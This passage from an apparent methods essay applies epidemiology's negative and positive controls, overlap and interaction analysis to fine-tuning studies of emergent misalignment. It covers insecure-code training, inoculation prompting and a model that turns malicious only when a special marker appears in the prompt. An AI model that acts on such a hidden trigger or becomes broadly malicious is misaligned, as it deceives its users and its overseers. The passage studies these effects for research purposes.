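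Medical researchers use the same arithmetic for combined treatments. *Effects of intravenous human albumin, enteral cilostazol, and combination therapy* divides the benefit of two treatments given after a brain haemorrhage into the effect of each alone and their interaction. It does not treat either one as working through the other, because patients are assigned to both at the same time. Content and surface also arrive together in a training set, so it would be a mistake to describe the surface as a step between the content and the behaviour.

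Interactions are hard to estimate precisely because the errors in all four cells add up. In Holyoak and Koh's experiment, the solution rates before the hint give an interaction of 69 − 38 − 33 + 13 = 11 points. With about 16 students per group, the standard error is roughly 22 points, so the true value could easily be zero or several times the estimate. A fine-tuning study can sample thousands of answers per cell, but they may all come from one or two trained models. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment often did not appear consistently across two runs, so variation between runs may hide an interaction however many answers researchers collect.

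### The overlap condition

A crossed design needs all four training sets to exist. Statisticians call the corresponding requirement for data the overlap condition:

0 < P(t = 1 | z) < 1 for every surface z.

Each surface has to occur both with and without the harmful content. If all the harmful examples are code and all the harmless ones are conversation, the probability of harmful content is 1 for code and 0 for conversation, and the data can't be used to separate the effect of harm from the effect of code. A statistical model will still produce estimates for harmless code and harmful conversation, but those estimates depend on an assumption about how the effects combine. Assuming that the effects add up rules out the gating that the researcher wanted to test for.

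Overlap becomes harder as the list of surface features grows. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 surfaces, each of which needs a harmful and a harmless version. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, describe the dilemma for statistical adjustment in general. Including more variables makes it more plausible that the analyst has dealt with all the confounding, but makes overlap less likely.

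*The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows why comparing harmful and harmless texts with similar embeddings can fail. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether positive reviews increase sales and needs to adjust for the type of product. The embeddings of "I loved this book!" and "I hated this movie!" contain the type of product, but they also contain the sentiment, which is the treatment. Adjusting for the embeddings leaves hardly any positive and negative reviews that count as comparable.

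Let R be the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve when predicting the treatment from the representation. Then at most a share R/α of the texts can have a predicted probability of treatment between α and 1 − α. For example, if a classifier can recognize the treatment with 1% error, at most 10% of the texts can have a probability between 0.1 and 0.9. The rest have few or no counterparts in the other group.

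In simulations with a true effect of 0.5, Neubrander and colleagues found that on average 99.98% of documents fell outside that range when the representation included the words that defined the treatment. Deleting those words first reduced the share to 1.7% and, with one common method of adjustment, reduced the bias from 0.09 to under 0.01. Removing every linear trace of the treatment from the representation also restored overlap, but it left a bias of 0.11, the same as with no adjustment, because it also removed the information about confounders.

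Matching harmful and harmless training examples on a model's activations risks the same failure, since activations reflect meaning as well as wording. Matching on token counts and format labels is safer because they can stay the same while the content changes. Deleting words works when a known list of words defines the treatment, as it may for sentiment, but it is less promising here because dangerous medical advice can differ from sound advice only in the dose it recommends.

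Researchers who train models can write the missing texts themselves, an option most observational studies lack. Li and colleagues, for example, turned a conversation about musical taste into a request for a Python function that returns the assistant's favourite kind of music. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, propose using language models to produce texts for experiments. But a rewritten text may change in more ways than intended. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, alter one feature of a text by steering a model's activations, and warn that this is rarely "surgical" because related features tend to change too.

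Rewriting can't fill some cells. A one-word answer can't contain a detailed safety warning. A prose description of an insecure program can preserve the security hole, but nobody can run the description, so the user no longer faces the same harm.

### When surface and content are inseparable

One might object that the most interesting cases are all like this. Insecure code harms the user because it is code that the user will run. The layout of a request also indicates what kind of task the model has, and the task is part of what the answer means. Liu and colleagues kept the harmful answers word for word the same, but acknowledge that presenting them as examples to continue or as evidence to consult gives the model different tasks. Fong and Grimmer similarly argue that the negative tone of an advertisement follows from the decision to attack an opponent, so it is part of the treatment and an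 analyst shouldn't adjust for it. On this view, harmful content can't exist without any trace of its usual surface.

This is correct for some features, but it weakens the broad causal claim as much as it weakens the demand for a control. If harm can't be separated from code, nobody can tell from the experiment whether harm was what mattered. Researchers should then narrow the claim to what they varied. When a feature can occur only together with the treatment, Fong and Grimmer allow the analyst to define the treatment as including it. The insecure-code result would become "fine-tuning on insecure code, written as code, can make a model broadly misaligned", which the experiment supports. This narrower claim would not support the idea that secretly harming users is what makes a model malicious, or a prediction about harmful advice in prose.

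This has a drawback, as Fong and Grimmer recognize, because theories are usually about the property and not the bundle. Wang and colleagues' models also became misaligned after training on bad advice, so code isn't necessary for the effect. But advice differs from insecure code in both content and surface, and the comparison doesn't show which of their shared properties causes the misalignment.

Some features can usually be separated even when others can't. Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, consider an instructor who wants a course description to attract more students. She can't change the subject from Bayesian statistics to organic chemistry, but she can make the description less formal, so they fix the subject in advance and look for effects only in the part she can change. A researcher could likewise decide before training that code is part of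 the content, then vary the programming language, answer length and wording of the requests. If the misalignment persists, the claim extends to those changes, but still not to harm that involves no code.

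## Negative controls in epidemiology

Unlike researchers who train models, epidemiologists usually cannot choose who gets vaccinated or what air people breathe. They can, however, look for a negative control, a comparison in which the supposed cause could not have had an effect. If the comparison still shows an association, something else produced it and may have distorted the main result too.

Negative controls come from laboratory experiments. A biologist testing whether a drug kills bacteria will also treat some dishes with the same liquid without the drug, or with a drug that has been destroyed by heat. If those bacteria also die, the liquid or the handling may be responsible. The biologist can also measure something the drug should not affect. Marc Lipsitch, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen and Ted Cohen proposed in 2010 that observational studies do the same. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026),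 in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit the three with popularizing the term in epidemiology.

### The two conditions

A negative-control outcome is one that the exposure cannot affect, such as death in a month without flu in a study of flu vaccination. A negative-control exposure is one that cannot affect the outcome, such as tomorrow's smog in a study of today's deaths. The researcher repeats the main analysis with the control in place of the real outcome or exposure.

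Lipsitch and his co-authors set two conditions for a negative control. First, a control outcome must have no causal link to the exposure being studied, and a control exposure must have none to the outcome being studied. Second, the hidden factors that could distort the main comparison must also be able to distort the comparison that uses the control. In a vaccine study, eye colour meets the first condition but not the second, because frailty can distort the main comparison but is unrelated to eye colour.

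A simple model shows why both conditions matter. Let A be 1 for vaccinated people and 0 for others, Y the outcome, N the control outcome and U a hidden factor such as frailty:

Y = βA + γU + noise

N = δU + noise.

The researcher wants β, the effect of the vaccine. The first condition keeps A out of the second equation, and the second condition puts U in both equations. If U differs by d on average between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, comparing the two groups gives β + γd for the main outcome and δd for the control outcome. If the control outcome differs between the groups, then d is not zero and the main estimate is biased. If it does not differ, d must be zero, at least in this model with a single hidden factor and unlimited data.

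Finding no effect on a negative control is evidence only against biases that would also affect the control. Suppose vaccinated people got tested for flu more often than unvaccinated people. That would raise their recorded flu cases but not their death rate before the flu season, so a control based on those deaths would not reveal the bias.

### Flu vaccination and deaths outside the flu season

Many observational studies had reported that older people who got a flu vaccine were much less likely to die during the flu season. Jackson, Jackson and colleagues (2006), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, tested this using eight years of data on 72,527 people aged 65 and over. They calculated the relative risk (the risk among vaccinated people divided by the risk among unvaccinated people) for three parts of the year.

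| Period | Relative risk of death | Relative risk of hospitalization for pneumonia or flu |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| During the flu season | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| After the flu season | 0.74 | 0.95 |

Before the season, when there was hardly any flu to prevent, vaccinated people were already 61% less likely to die, most likely because healthier people were more inclined to get vaccinated. The figure of 0.56 therefore doesn't show that the vaccine prevented 44% of deaths. The researchers tried to correct for differences in health using the diagnoses in patients' medical records, but the adjusted estimates were even further from 1 in all three periods.

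They concluded that the bias was large enough to account for the whole apparent benefit. The benefit that would remain without the bias is harder to estimate. Dividing the ratio during the season by the ratio before it gives 0.56/0.39 = 1.44, as if the vaccine had raised the death rate by 44%. Dividing by the ratio after the season instead gives 0.76, a reduction of 24%. The two results differ because the bias shrank over time. If the bias during the season was midway between the two (0.54 on a ratio scale), the result would be about 1.04, or almost no effect. The same calculation for hospitalization gives 0.99. These estimates are too rough to rule out a real benefit of a few percent.

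*Effect of influenza vaccination on hospitalizations*, a larger study of Kaiser Permanente health plan members in California, found such a benefit. It covers about 68,000 pneumonia hospitalizations over 11 years. Vaccinated people again had a lower risk before the flu season, but the gap widened when flu arrived. From this widening, the researchers estimated that the vaccine prevented 8.5% of hospitalizations for pneumonia and flu among people aged 65 and over (95% confidence interval 3.3% to 13.5%). They found no significant effect on hospitalizations for injuries, which flu vaccination should not prevent. So a failed control can discredit an estimate without showing that the true effect is zero.

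### A large bias in the control outcome

The same bias can affect two outcomes very differently. Lyth, Spreco and colleagues (2026), in *Healthy vaccinee effect in the evaluation of updated COVID-19 vaccines*, studied 245,696 people aged 65 and over in southeast Sweden from October 2024 to March 2025. After they adjusted for age, sex, country of birth and recorded illness, the vaccine appeared to prevent 75% of COVID-19 hospitalizations. Their control outcome was death from any cause, which they assumed the vaccine would not affect within six months. Yet vaccinated people died at 0.43 times the rate of unvaccinated people.

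This control does not strictly meet the first condition, because a COVID-19 vaccine can prevent deaths from COVID-19. But when the researchers removed the 519 people who had been hospitalized with the disease, the ratio barely changed, to 0.45. The ratio was also lower in the first 90 days (0.34) than afterwards (0.60). This would happen if the frailest people had not been vaccinated and many of them died early, leaving a healthier unvaccinated group.

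A hidden difference of this size does not necessarily discredit the 75% figure. Among people who had not received the previous year's vaccine, the control came close to passing, with a ratio of 0.90 and a confidence interval that included 1. The new vaccine still appeared to prevent 65% of hospitalizations in that group, although the confidence interval was wide (34% to 82%) because only ten of the vaccinated people went to hospital with COVID-19. Lyth and colleagues suspect that very frail people were less likely both to get the vaccine and to receive emergency hospital care. Frailty would then distort death rates much more than hospitalization rates, making γ much smaller than δ in the model.

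### Pollution on the day after a death

A control exposure works in the same way. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022) examined more than three million deaths in seven states in *Short term exposure to air pollution and mortality in the US*. For each death, they compared air pollution near the person's home around the day of death with pollution on the same weekday in other weeks of that month. This compares each person only with themselves, so lasting traits such as smoking or poverty cannot confound the result. A holiday that affects both traffic and medical care still can, as can other things that change from day to day.

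They therefore added pollution on the day *after* the death to the analysis. That later pollution cannot have caused the death, but it probably shares most of the hidden day-to-day influences. The table shows the change in deaths for an increase of 10 micrograms per cubic metre in fine particles, or 10 parts per billion in the two gases.

| Pollutant | Pollution up to the day of death | Pollution on the next day | Corrected estimate |
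|---|---|---|---|
| Fine particles | +0.73% | −0.36% | +1.09% |
| Ozone | +0.20% | +0.19% | about 0% |
| Nitrogen dioxide | +0.19% | −0.05% | +0.23% |

Ozone on the day after a death predicted deaths about as well as ozone before it, so a hidden factor may explain the whole association. Fine particles also failed the test, but their level on the next day was negatively associated with deaths. Whatever caused that negative association probably also made the particles look less harmful than they are, so the failure strengthens the evidence that they do harm.

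The corrected estimates come from subtracting the second column of percentages from the first. This subtraction is valid only if the hidden factor is related equally to pollution on both days, which the researchers call reasonable but not certain. A second correction, which used deaths from fatty liver disease as a control outcome, raised the ozone estimate to 0.30% instead of lowering it to zero. The study therefore leaves the effect of ozone unclear.

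A pair of controls can replace the assumption of equal bias with a weaker one. In the model above, let Z be a control exposure that also depends on U. The analyst predicts Y from A and Z, and then predicts N from A and Z. Call the coefficients of A in the two regressions b_Y and b_N, and those of Z c_Y and c_N. Z has no effect of its own on either outcome, so its coefficients reflect only U, and c_Y/c_N equals γ/δ. This ratio converts the bias in the control into the bias in the main estimate:

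β = b_Y − (c_Y/c_N) b_N.

Miao, Shi and colleagues (2018) developed a more general version in *A confounding bridge approach for double negative control inference on causal effects*. They applied it to fine-particle pollution and daily deaths in three cities, using the next day's pollution as the control exposure and the previous day's deaths as the control outcome. They found signs of hidden confounding in Philadelphia. After correcting for it, they still found a short-term effect on deaths there, but they detected none in New York or Boston. The formula is unreliable when Z is only weakly related to the control outcome, because c_N is then close to zero and small errors in it can greatly change the answer.

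### How a control can mislead

Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, argue that these tests can wrongly indicate confounding and can also miss real confounding. A control can show an association because of a different bias, such as measurement error, missing data or how people were selected into the study. For example, if a hospital records deaths less completely for unvaccinated patients, the control may show a difference between equally healthy groups. The difference would indicate a real problem with the study, but frailty would not be its cause.

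A negative control can also miss bias when opposing biases cancel in the control outcome. Suppose vaccinated people are healthier than others, which lowers their rate of the control outcome by 3 percentage points, but also older, which raises it by 3 points. The control then shows no difference. If health has twice as large an effect on the main outcome and age has the same effect as on the control, the main estimate is off by −6 + 3 = −3 points. The control misses this bias, even though the same hidden factors affect both outcomes, because the relative strengths of those factors differ between the two.

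A null result may reflect a lack of data. Even a large study cannot prove that a control effect is exactly zero, and a small bias in the control may accompany a large one in the main result. If the hidden factor affects the main outcome ten times as strongly as the control outcome, a half-point difference in the control that the study is too small to detect corresponds to a five-point bias in the main result. Penning de Vries and Groenwold therefore recommend judging the power of the test by the bias it could reveal in the main estimate. Conversely, a clear failure of the control can correspond to a trivial bias in the main result.

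The assumption of no causal link may also be wrong. *Relative Effectiveness of the MF59®‐Adjuvanted Influenza Vaccine* cites evidence that older people hospitalized with flu may be more likely to be hospitalized with an injury, so a flu vaccine could affect injuries, even though they seem like a safe control outcome. The researchers, who were comparing vaccines in about 4.3 million people, added other controls after the fact, including appendicitis, cataracts and nail disorders. A flu vaccine is very unlikely to affect nails, but frailty may not affect them much either, so choosing a control outcome that the vaccine is less likely to affect can make it harder to detect confounding.

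### Choosing a control

Bots and colleagues advise researchers to name the suspected source of bias before looking for a control, state which direction they expect it to push the result, and decide whether to detect the bias or correct for it. The researchers should then list candidate controls with no causal link to the variable of interest, using subject knowledge, earlier studies, published lists or an automated search that someone checks by hand.

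Researchers should next examine whether each candidate control shares the suspected bias, and a diagram of the common causes can help. A perfect match is rare, so they should decide in advance how much overlap is enough. They also need to check that the data record the control reliably and that it is common enough to give a precise estimate. Before running the analysis, they should write down which results they would count as null.

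Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Of these, 43.5% did not specify the type of bias they were addressing, and only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison. Without that explanation, a reader cannot tell whether a null result on the control is evidence against bias in the main comparison.

Adding more controls does not always make a study more convincing. If one control points to an upward bias and another to a downward one, their average may suggest no bias. Bots and colleagues mention that researchers could rank the controls beforehand by how well they seem to meet the conditions, and give the best ones more weight. Another approach uses dozens of controls to estimate an empirical null, the spread of effects that appears when the true effect is zero.

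### Controls in randomized experiments

Experiments with random assignment can still need negative controls, because the assigned treatment may combine several possible causes. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) defines three kinds of control for experiments and illustrates them with the effect of caffeinated coffee on blood pressure. Let Y(w) be the change in a person's blood pressure after treatment w.

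A null treatment control is a treatment that should produce no change, such as sitting quietly, so that Y(w) = 0. A null outcome control is a different measurement that should stay at zero under the real treatment, such as the change in flexibility after drinking coffee. A null contrast control is a difference between two treatments that should be zero, such as the effect of caffeinated rather than decaffeinated coffee on short-term body weight. Negative-control exposures and outcomes from epidemiology are both contrast controls. Researchers can observe the first two kinds of control directly, but they have to estimate a contrast because the same person can't receive each treatment alone at the same time.

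A null control is used to reveal influences that should not be there, while a placebo is used to isolate the effect of one ingredient, so a placebo is usually not a null control. For example, decaffeinated coffee is a good comparison for caffeinated coffee because it contains nearly everything except the caffeine. Comparing the two isolates the effect of the caffeine, whereas comparing caffeinated coffee with no drink would estimate the effect of the whole cup. Decaffeinated coffee may still raise blood pressure, since drinking any fluid can do so in some people, but it works as a placebo even if its own effect is large.

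An experiment on brain stimulation used two control groups. Some participants received a current through electrodes, others wore electrodes without a current, and a third group had neither. The researchers expected no short-term improvement in the third group, but the response accuracy of some of its members changed significantly. Hunter and colleagues conclude that researchers should be cautious about attributing changes in accuracy to the stimulation.

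They also describe an experiment that separated the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message. Researchers sent some American state legislators a letter warning that fact-checkers might expose false statements. Others received a neutral letter saying that a study of politicians' accuracy was under way, and the rest received nothing. The legislators who got the warning made significantly fewer false statements than the other two groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. The warning therefore seems to have mattered more than the knowledge of being studied.

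Researchers can also use controls to choose between versions of a treatment. In a survey experiment on support for military force, researchers told some people that an imaginary country was a democracy and told others that it was not. Those told it was a democracy were also more likely to assume that it was rich, mostly white and Christian, and in Europe. In a follow-up experiment, researchers used these beliefs as controls to compare several versions of the survey. A version that isolated democracy would leave the beliefs unchanged, and one version changed them less than the others did.

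Language-model training studies are experiments of this kind. A control training set, such as sound advice in the same layout as the harmful advice, can serve as a placebo that isolates the effect of the harmful content. If the researcher claims that only harmful content changes the model, the same set can also serve as a negative control, because training on it should then have no effect.

### Positive controls

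A positive control is a comparison in which an effect is known to exist. If an experiment doesn't detect that effect, it would probably have missed others too. For example, in a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming a protective film, researchers treat some samples with an antibiotic known to prevent the film completely and leave others untreated. If film appears despite the antibiotic, or doesn't appear in the untreated samples, they can't trust the results for the new compounds. OHDSI's *Chapter 18 Method Validity*, from a handbook for research with health records, describes both positive and negative controls as questions whose answers are already known.

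Positive controls can also catch errors that negative controls miss. Suppose a database randomly mislabels a fifth of vaccinated people as unvaccinated and a fifth of unvaccinated people as vaccinated. The two groups become more alike, so any real effect looks smaller. An effect of zero remains zero, so the negative control passes. An outcome that the vaccine is known to prevent would reveal the problem, because the vaccine's estimated effect on it would be too small.

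A very strong positive control can help identify an implausibly large result. Hunter and colleagues describe a proposal for checking studies of violent video games. In these studies, players complete word fragments such as "KI__", and researchers count aggressive answers such as "KILL". The proposal adds a group that plays no game but is told to give as many aggressive answers as possible. If the game appears to have a larger effect than that instruction, the finding is suspect.

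## Control training sets: same surface, different content

Betley and colleagues compared the insecure code with two control training sets. As Dubiński and colleagues describe them, the first pairs the same user messages with secure code. The second keeps the insecure answers but changes the user messages to ask openly for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a course on secure programming. Neither set produced the broad misalignment that GPT-4o showed in about 20% of its answers after training on the insecure code.

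### What the two code controls hold fixed

The prompts in the secure set match those in the insecure set in every respect, including wording, length and unfinished code templates, and the answers in both sets are Python programs. If any of these features, or training on thousands of programs, had made the model malicious, the secure set should have had the same effect. The answers match less closely. A secure program can differ from an insecure one by a single number that sets who may read a file, but it can also need extra lines to check user input, so the secure answers could be somewhat longer on average.

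The educational set has exactly the same answers as the insecure set, so every target token yₜ in the loss function is the same and only the prompt x differs. So learning to write insecure code is not enough to produce misaligned answers to the standard questions. Betley and colleagues suggested that the stated purpose makes the difference because it explains the assistant's answer without implying bad intent.

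These results are strong evidence against a pure format explanation, in which code or its layout alone causes the harmful behavior. They do not rule out gating, because neither set presents the harmful content in a different format. The educational set also adds a surface feature, since its user messages repeatedly mention teaching or legitimate purposes and the test questions never do. A model could learn to be malicious only after such wording, and the standard questions would not reveal it.

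Dubiński and colleagues trained seven GPT-4.1 models on the educational set and then put similar wording around the test questions, with a sentence about preparing class materials at the start and a note at the end saying that the answer was for legitimate purposes and contained no intentional errors. The misalignment rate rose from near zero to 7.1%. Seven models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wording, so the wording alone doesn't produce misaligned answers.

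GPT-4o, the model in the original experiment, had a misalignment rate of only 0.3% with the classroom wording and 0.4% with the questions inside a template for a web application. The original conclusion is therefore much better supported for GPT-4o than for GPT-4.1. But after training on the insecure code in the main dataset, GPT-4o's misalignment rate also depends on format, rising from 20% to 65% when the prompts resemble coding tasks.

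### Harmless content with the same effect

A control set can show that content matters without showing which property of the content is responsible. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers that express unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The answers in their control set express popular tastes. They generated both sets from the same range of topics and situations and asked for one-sentence answers for both, so length and layout should differ little. Only the unpopular tastes led to emergent misalignment.

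An odd taste, such as liking recorder solos, harms nobody, so either harmfulness is too narrow a description of the deep cause, or the model associates odd tastes with something worse. Tan and colleagues favour the second explanation and suggest that the model associates the training data with ill intent even when no answer is malicious. The control can't show which explanation is right, because the two training sets differ in how popular their tastes are and in everything the model associates with popularity.

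### Rewriting the format and keeping the content

Li and colleagues ran the converse test, changing the format while trying to keep the content. They rewrote bad medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences as code, and insecure code as advice. They then trained models on the original and rewritten versions and asked both sets of models the usual eight questions. For every model and dataset they tried, training on the rewritten version produced less misalignment than training on the original, with an average relative reduction of 52.5%.

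If the rewrites preserved the content, format evidently matters. But about half the effect remained on average, as one would expect if a deep cause contributed to the original result. How much of the drop is due to format depends on the quality of the rewrites, which varies among the examples Li and colleagues give.

The aesthetic example is the most faithful, because the Python function returns the original sentence about recorder solos word for word. But the sentence is now a program's output, which expresses a preference less directly.

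In the medical example, someone asks whether a new exercise routine and dietary supplements will affect their eligibility to donate blood. The assistant wrongly replies that either one rules out donation and that the person should avoid both for at least six months. The code version turns the person's details into data fields with names like "started_new_exercise_routine". It can keep the false rule, but it no longer includes a worried person asking about their own health.

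The insecure-code example changes the most when rewritten as advice. In the original, the assistant completes a program that checks web addresses, using a pattern with a dot that matches any character. An attacker could register a similar-looking address that passes the check, and the assistant doesn't mention this flaw. In the advice version, it recommends the same pattern, points out the dot and dismisses a fix as "unnecessary fussiness". The flaw is no longer hidden, so if secrecy is part of what makes insecure code so effective, the rewrite removed part of the cause.

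The results are also only partly consistent with Li and colleagues' conclusion that data in an advice format, which is closer to the test questions, produce more misalignment than data in a code format. The medical and aesthetic results agree with it, but insecure code produced less misalignment when converted to advice, when by the same reasoning it should have produced more.

Suppose the advice format adds f percentage points to the misalignment rate, compared with code, and any rewriting subtracts c points because it loses some content. Turning advice into code then changes the rate by −f − c, and turning code into advice changes it by f − c. Both changes were reductions, so under these assumptions rewriting lowers the rate by more than the advice format raises it (c > f).

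The assumptions may be wrong, because f and c need not be the same for every dataset. Content and format may interact: medical advice may cause the most misalignment when written as advice, and insecure code when written as code, since code harms the person who runs it. To help separate these possibilities, researchers could turn the medical advice into code, turn it back into advice and train a model on the result. The format would then match the original, so any remaining fall in misalignment would measure what the rewriting had lost.

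All eight test questions are ordinary conversation, so the fall of 52.5% could reflect weaker learning, a failure to express what the model learned, or both.

### An apparent cure that depended on length

Even a control set with identical prompts can differ from the main set in its answers. Rao and colleagues paired each of 6,000 financial questions with a risky answer from an existing dataset and a safe one written by GPT-4o. Because the questions were the same, the two sets matched in topic, wording and type of request, but the safe answers were considerably longer.

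The researchers tested whether a model could move back and forth between good and bad behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in three phases, either on risky, safe and then risky answers, or on safe, risky and then safe ones. To check whether the size of the update mattered, they used both a very small adapter and a larger one applied to more of the network. During training they repeatedly sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions.

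With both adapters, the misalignment seemed to disappear after 40 safe examples, and in the small-adapter runs the second risky phase did not bring it back. These results looked like strong evidence that emergent misalignment is shallow and that a little good data can protect a model against it.

Rao and colleagues then adjusted the safe answers so that each had about as many tokens as its risky counterpart. This time, the second risky phase did make the model misaligned again, and they saw similar trends with medical advice. They summarize this as the disappearance of rapid realignment, but the change they describe most clearly is the loss of the apparent protection. A model could still recover when trained on safe answers of matched length, but it could also relapse.

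It is unclear why length had this effect. A longer answer gives the model more tokens to learn from, so 40 long answers may retrain it more than 40 short ones. Length is also hard to separate from content here. Safe financial advice usually includes warnings and conditions, so a shorter safe answer may be less cautious. Rao and colleagues aimed to preserve the meaning, but a second version that lengthened the risky answers instead would have been a useful check. If both versions gave the same result, missing warnings could not explain it.

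The length difference affected a claim about removing misalignment, and it doesn't show that length caused the misalignment. Still, it is a reason to compare the lengths of secure and insecure code before relying on that control.

### Inoculation prompting

The educational code resembles a method that Tan and colleagues call inoculation prompting. Researchers add a system prompt (an instruction before the conversation that tells the model how to behave) to the training examples. This prompt instructs the model to show the trait they don't want, and they leave it out when they test or use the model. The unwanted trait should then appear less often than after ordinary training on the same data.

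Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers to mathematics problems that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always respond in Spanish", 75% of the trained model's answers to a set of short test questions were in English in capital letters. When the training prompt was about capitals instead, 96% were in Spanish without capitals. Both figures come from tests with a system prompt that asked for concise answers. Without that request, the share of answers in capitalized English fell to 35%.

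The same method reduces emergent misalignment. Training with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly lowered the misalignment rate for datasets of insecure code, unpopular tastes and gaming the criteria of a task. The models still wrote insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation reduced misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models.

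Tan and colleagues attribute this to how surprising the training answers are. Training changes the weights most when the model gives the target answer a low probability. If the prompt has already asked for malice, a malicious answer is less surprising, so training pushes the model less toward being malicious everywhere. The educational set could work the same way, since a request for insecure code makes insecure code the expected answer. Models trained on that set still wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original set. With the system prompt "I'm teaching a class on cybersecurity", they also gave some misaligned answers, while the original model gave none.

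### Conditionalization

An inoculation prompt describes the unwanted trait, but it is also a fixed piece of text that is present throughout training and absent from the test. This difference between training and test might suppress a trait regardless of what the text means.

*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (Riché and Warncke, 2026) calls this second effect "conditionalization". A trait is conditionalized to a pattern if, after fine-tuning, it is much stronger when the prompt contains that pattern than across varied prompts that lack it. This is a learned form of gating. To measure it, Riché and Warncke replaced the inoculation prompt with irrelevant statements, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise", or irrelevant roles, such as a perfume designer in New York. These prompts contain no request for the trait, so any suppression they cause must come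 from something other than inoculation.

They tested seven set-ups from earlier work on inoculation, two of them in two versions, for nine comparisons in total. They rate the suppression by irrelevant prompts as strong in two comparisons and moderate in five. One was inconclusive. In the last, which used Spanish and capital letters, irrelevant prompts made the traits spread *more* to unfamiliar questions. Most results come from a single training run per condition, with weaker models than GPT-4.1.

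For insecure code, one irrelevant prompt significantly reduced emergent misalignment. So did switching between two neutral prompts. Models trained with Qwen's default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant" were less misaligned than models both trained and tested with that same "helpful assistant" prompt. A researcher who changed the system prompt between training and testing for convenience could therefore mistake the resulting drop in misalignment for evidence that a treatment worked.

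Riché and Warncke also replaced the single inoculation prompt with many paraphrases, up to several thousand in the larger datasets, so that the meaning stayed the same but the model no longer saw one fixed string. When training taught French and a playful tone together, a fixed prompt meant to inoculate against playfulness suppressed both. With paraphrases, most of the French came back and playfulness rose only slightly.

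Paraphrasing weakened the prompts in other set-ups. It eliminated the reduction in emergent misalignment for insecure code, removed most of it for the dataset about gaming the criteria of a task, and left only a slight reduction for bad medical advice. If the prompts worked only through their meaning, the paraphrases should have kept more of the effect. But Riché and Warncke acknowledge that paraphrasing might also slow the learning that real inoculation depends on, so the size of the loss doesn't measure conditionalization exactly.

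If a prompt asks for precisely what the training answers contain, such as insecure code, the model may already give those answers a high probability. The loss then has little room to fall, so the model learns little of anything, which can be mistaken for selective suppression. Riché and Warncke suspect this happened with the only inoculation prompt that worked in their insecure-code set-up.

To keep these effects apart, they recommend irrelevant prompts as an additional baseline. They also suggest three unrelated system prompts: one for the baseline training, one for the treatment training and one for the test. Both models then face a change of prompt between training and testing, so a difference between them is less likely to reflect that change alone. Leaving the system prompt empty doesn't fully solve the problem, because a model can learn even the special markers around it as part of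 the pattern.

### Evidence that meaning still matters

Riché and Warncke think that when inoculation prompting works well, it mainly involves genuine inoculation, which affects the unwanted trait more than others. They don't claim that conditionalization explains the whole effect, and they could not determine how much each contributes.

Tan and colleagues found direct evidence that a prompt's meaning matters. One of their effective prompts for insecure code describes a model that writes code for users, often with a subtle error, but is otherwise helpful and honest. Their placebo keeps the same opening and ending but replaces the part about errors with a remark that users often ask for code. Neither the placebo nor a meaningless marker prevented emergent misalignment. Both were fixed strings that were removed at test time, so under conditionalization, both should have helped.

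One model was trained on 6,000 insecure programs whose prompts contained a special marker and 6,000 secure programs whose prompts did not. The model became misaligned only when the marker was present. An inoculation prompt that described malice in response to "an unusual token" prevented most of the misalignment, even though it didn't name the marker. Prompts that mentioned malice or unusual behaviour without a trigger were much less effective.

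Another experiment keeps the wording identical and changes what it means to the model. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to speak German as "Alice" and Spanish as "Bob", then trained it on German answers. After this second stage, the model spoke German as Bob too if the training prompt had been "You are a helpful assistant", but still spoke Spanish as Bob if it had been "You are Alice". When they skipped the first stage, the model spoke German as Bob even after training with "You are Alice", so the prompt's effect apparently depended on what the model had already learned about Alice.

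Skipping the first stage also meant that Bob had never learned Spanish, so the two conditions differed in more than Alice's meaning. In a similar experiment that used capital letters instead of German, the prompt about Alice had a weaker effect. The German experiment still rules out more than a comparison of two differently worded prompts would, because no difference in wording can explain its result.

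Irrelevant prompts sometimes reduced emergent misalignment while leaving the narrow behaviour mostly intact. This pattern is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that a prompt's meaning caused the effect. One possible reason, given in a reply in the discussion under Riché and Warncke's post, is that researchers usually test the narrow behaviour on prompts like the training data, and misalignment on very different questions. Any change of prompt may then weaken misalignment first, whatever the prompt means.

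Even among relevant prompts, the exact wording can affect how well they work. Tan and colleagues found that "You are malicious" almost eliminated emergent misalignment, whereas "You are evil" was significantly less effective. In a subliminal-learning experiment with owls, a training prompt about *hating* owls blocked the preference for them, but one about loving birds did not, so the word "owl" seems to have mattered more than the attitude. The prompts that Anthropic's researchers tested also varied in effectiveness, and how strongly a prompt elicited a behaviour beforehand was only a noisy predictor of how well it inoculated against that behaviour.

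An inoculation prompt can work partly through its meaning and still leave behind misalignment that other prompts bring out. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt, then tested it with other system prompts. Misalignment returned even with harmless ones, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". The highest rate across their tests of these models was 31%. The harmless prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

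Shared wording doesn't fully predict which prompts will bring a behaviour back after inoculation prompting. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports that prompts are more likely to do so if they produce activations similar to those from the inoculation context. Surface features also affect activations, so they may still contribute to the effect.

### Explanations that survive each control

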